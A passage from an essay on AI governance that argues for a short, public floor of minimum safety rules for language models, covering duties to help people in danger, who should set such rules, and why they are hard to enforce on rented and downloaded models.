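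A useful floor would also include a few duties to help, such as telling someone in immediate danger where to find safety, because a model can do as much harm by staying silent as by failing to refuse. An assistant that gives a beaten wife accurate Catholic teaching on marriage, but doesn't tell her where to get help, may break no rule on the list of refusals that people tend to imagine. Duties to help will be harder to agree on than refusals, because they require a community's own assistant to say something the community may not want it to say. The duty to direct people in immediate danger to safety is worth insisting on anyway, since they can't wait for communities to agree.

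At present, the large companies set most of the floor through their usage policies. They know their models best, but they have a commercial reason to forbid whatever embarrasses them, and can end up blocking questions from health workers as well as from poisoners. Governments have more right to make such rules but can be worse at it. A state that dislikes a minority could declare that minority's history or religion a severe harm. If the rules were put to a vote, group-aware consensus would let a small group that wants to do something terrible block the rule against it, while majority rule may turn the majority's tastes into part of the floor.

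A floor is more likely to deserve wide support if it is short, public and open to challenge from people outside the companies. It also needs examples of what each rule allows and forbids. Peter and Devlin criticise earlier attempts to write universal principles without a particular use in mind, which produced rules such as "should not pretend to know the user personally". That rule makes sense for a chatbot talking to a stranger, but not for a game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend. "Don't help people make weapons" has the same fault, because it could stop a history teacher from explaining how gunpowder changed warfare.

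Even a perfect floor has to apply to the models people use. A company that rents out its model can enforce the floor by filtering requests, watching for abuse and closing accounts. This is the best safety argument for renting, though someone must be able to read at least some of what users write. When a group runs an open-weight model as a public service, a regulator or court can hold the group responsible, and app stores and hosting sites can remove the service. Each of these checks depends on knowing who runs the service. Several also return power to private companies, whose control many communities were trying to escape.

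Nobody can enforce minimum safety rules on a model that someone has already downloaded. That person can train away the refusals in private, and a licence that forbids this is no use unless someone finds out. Filtering the original training text could still keep knowledge of nerve agents out of the model, though it would do little against blackmail. Decisions about the worst dangers therefore have to come before the developer releases the model, and a community that adapts it later cannot recall the copies.
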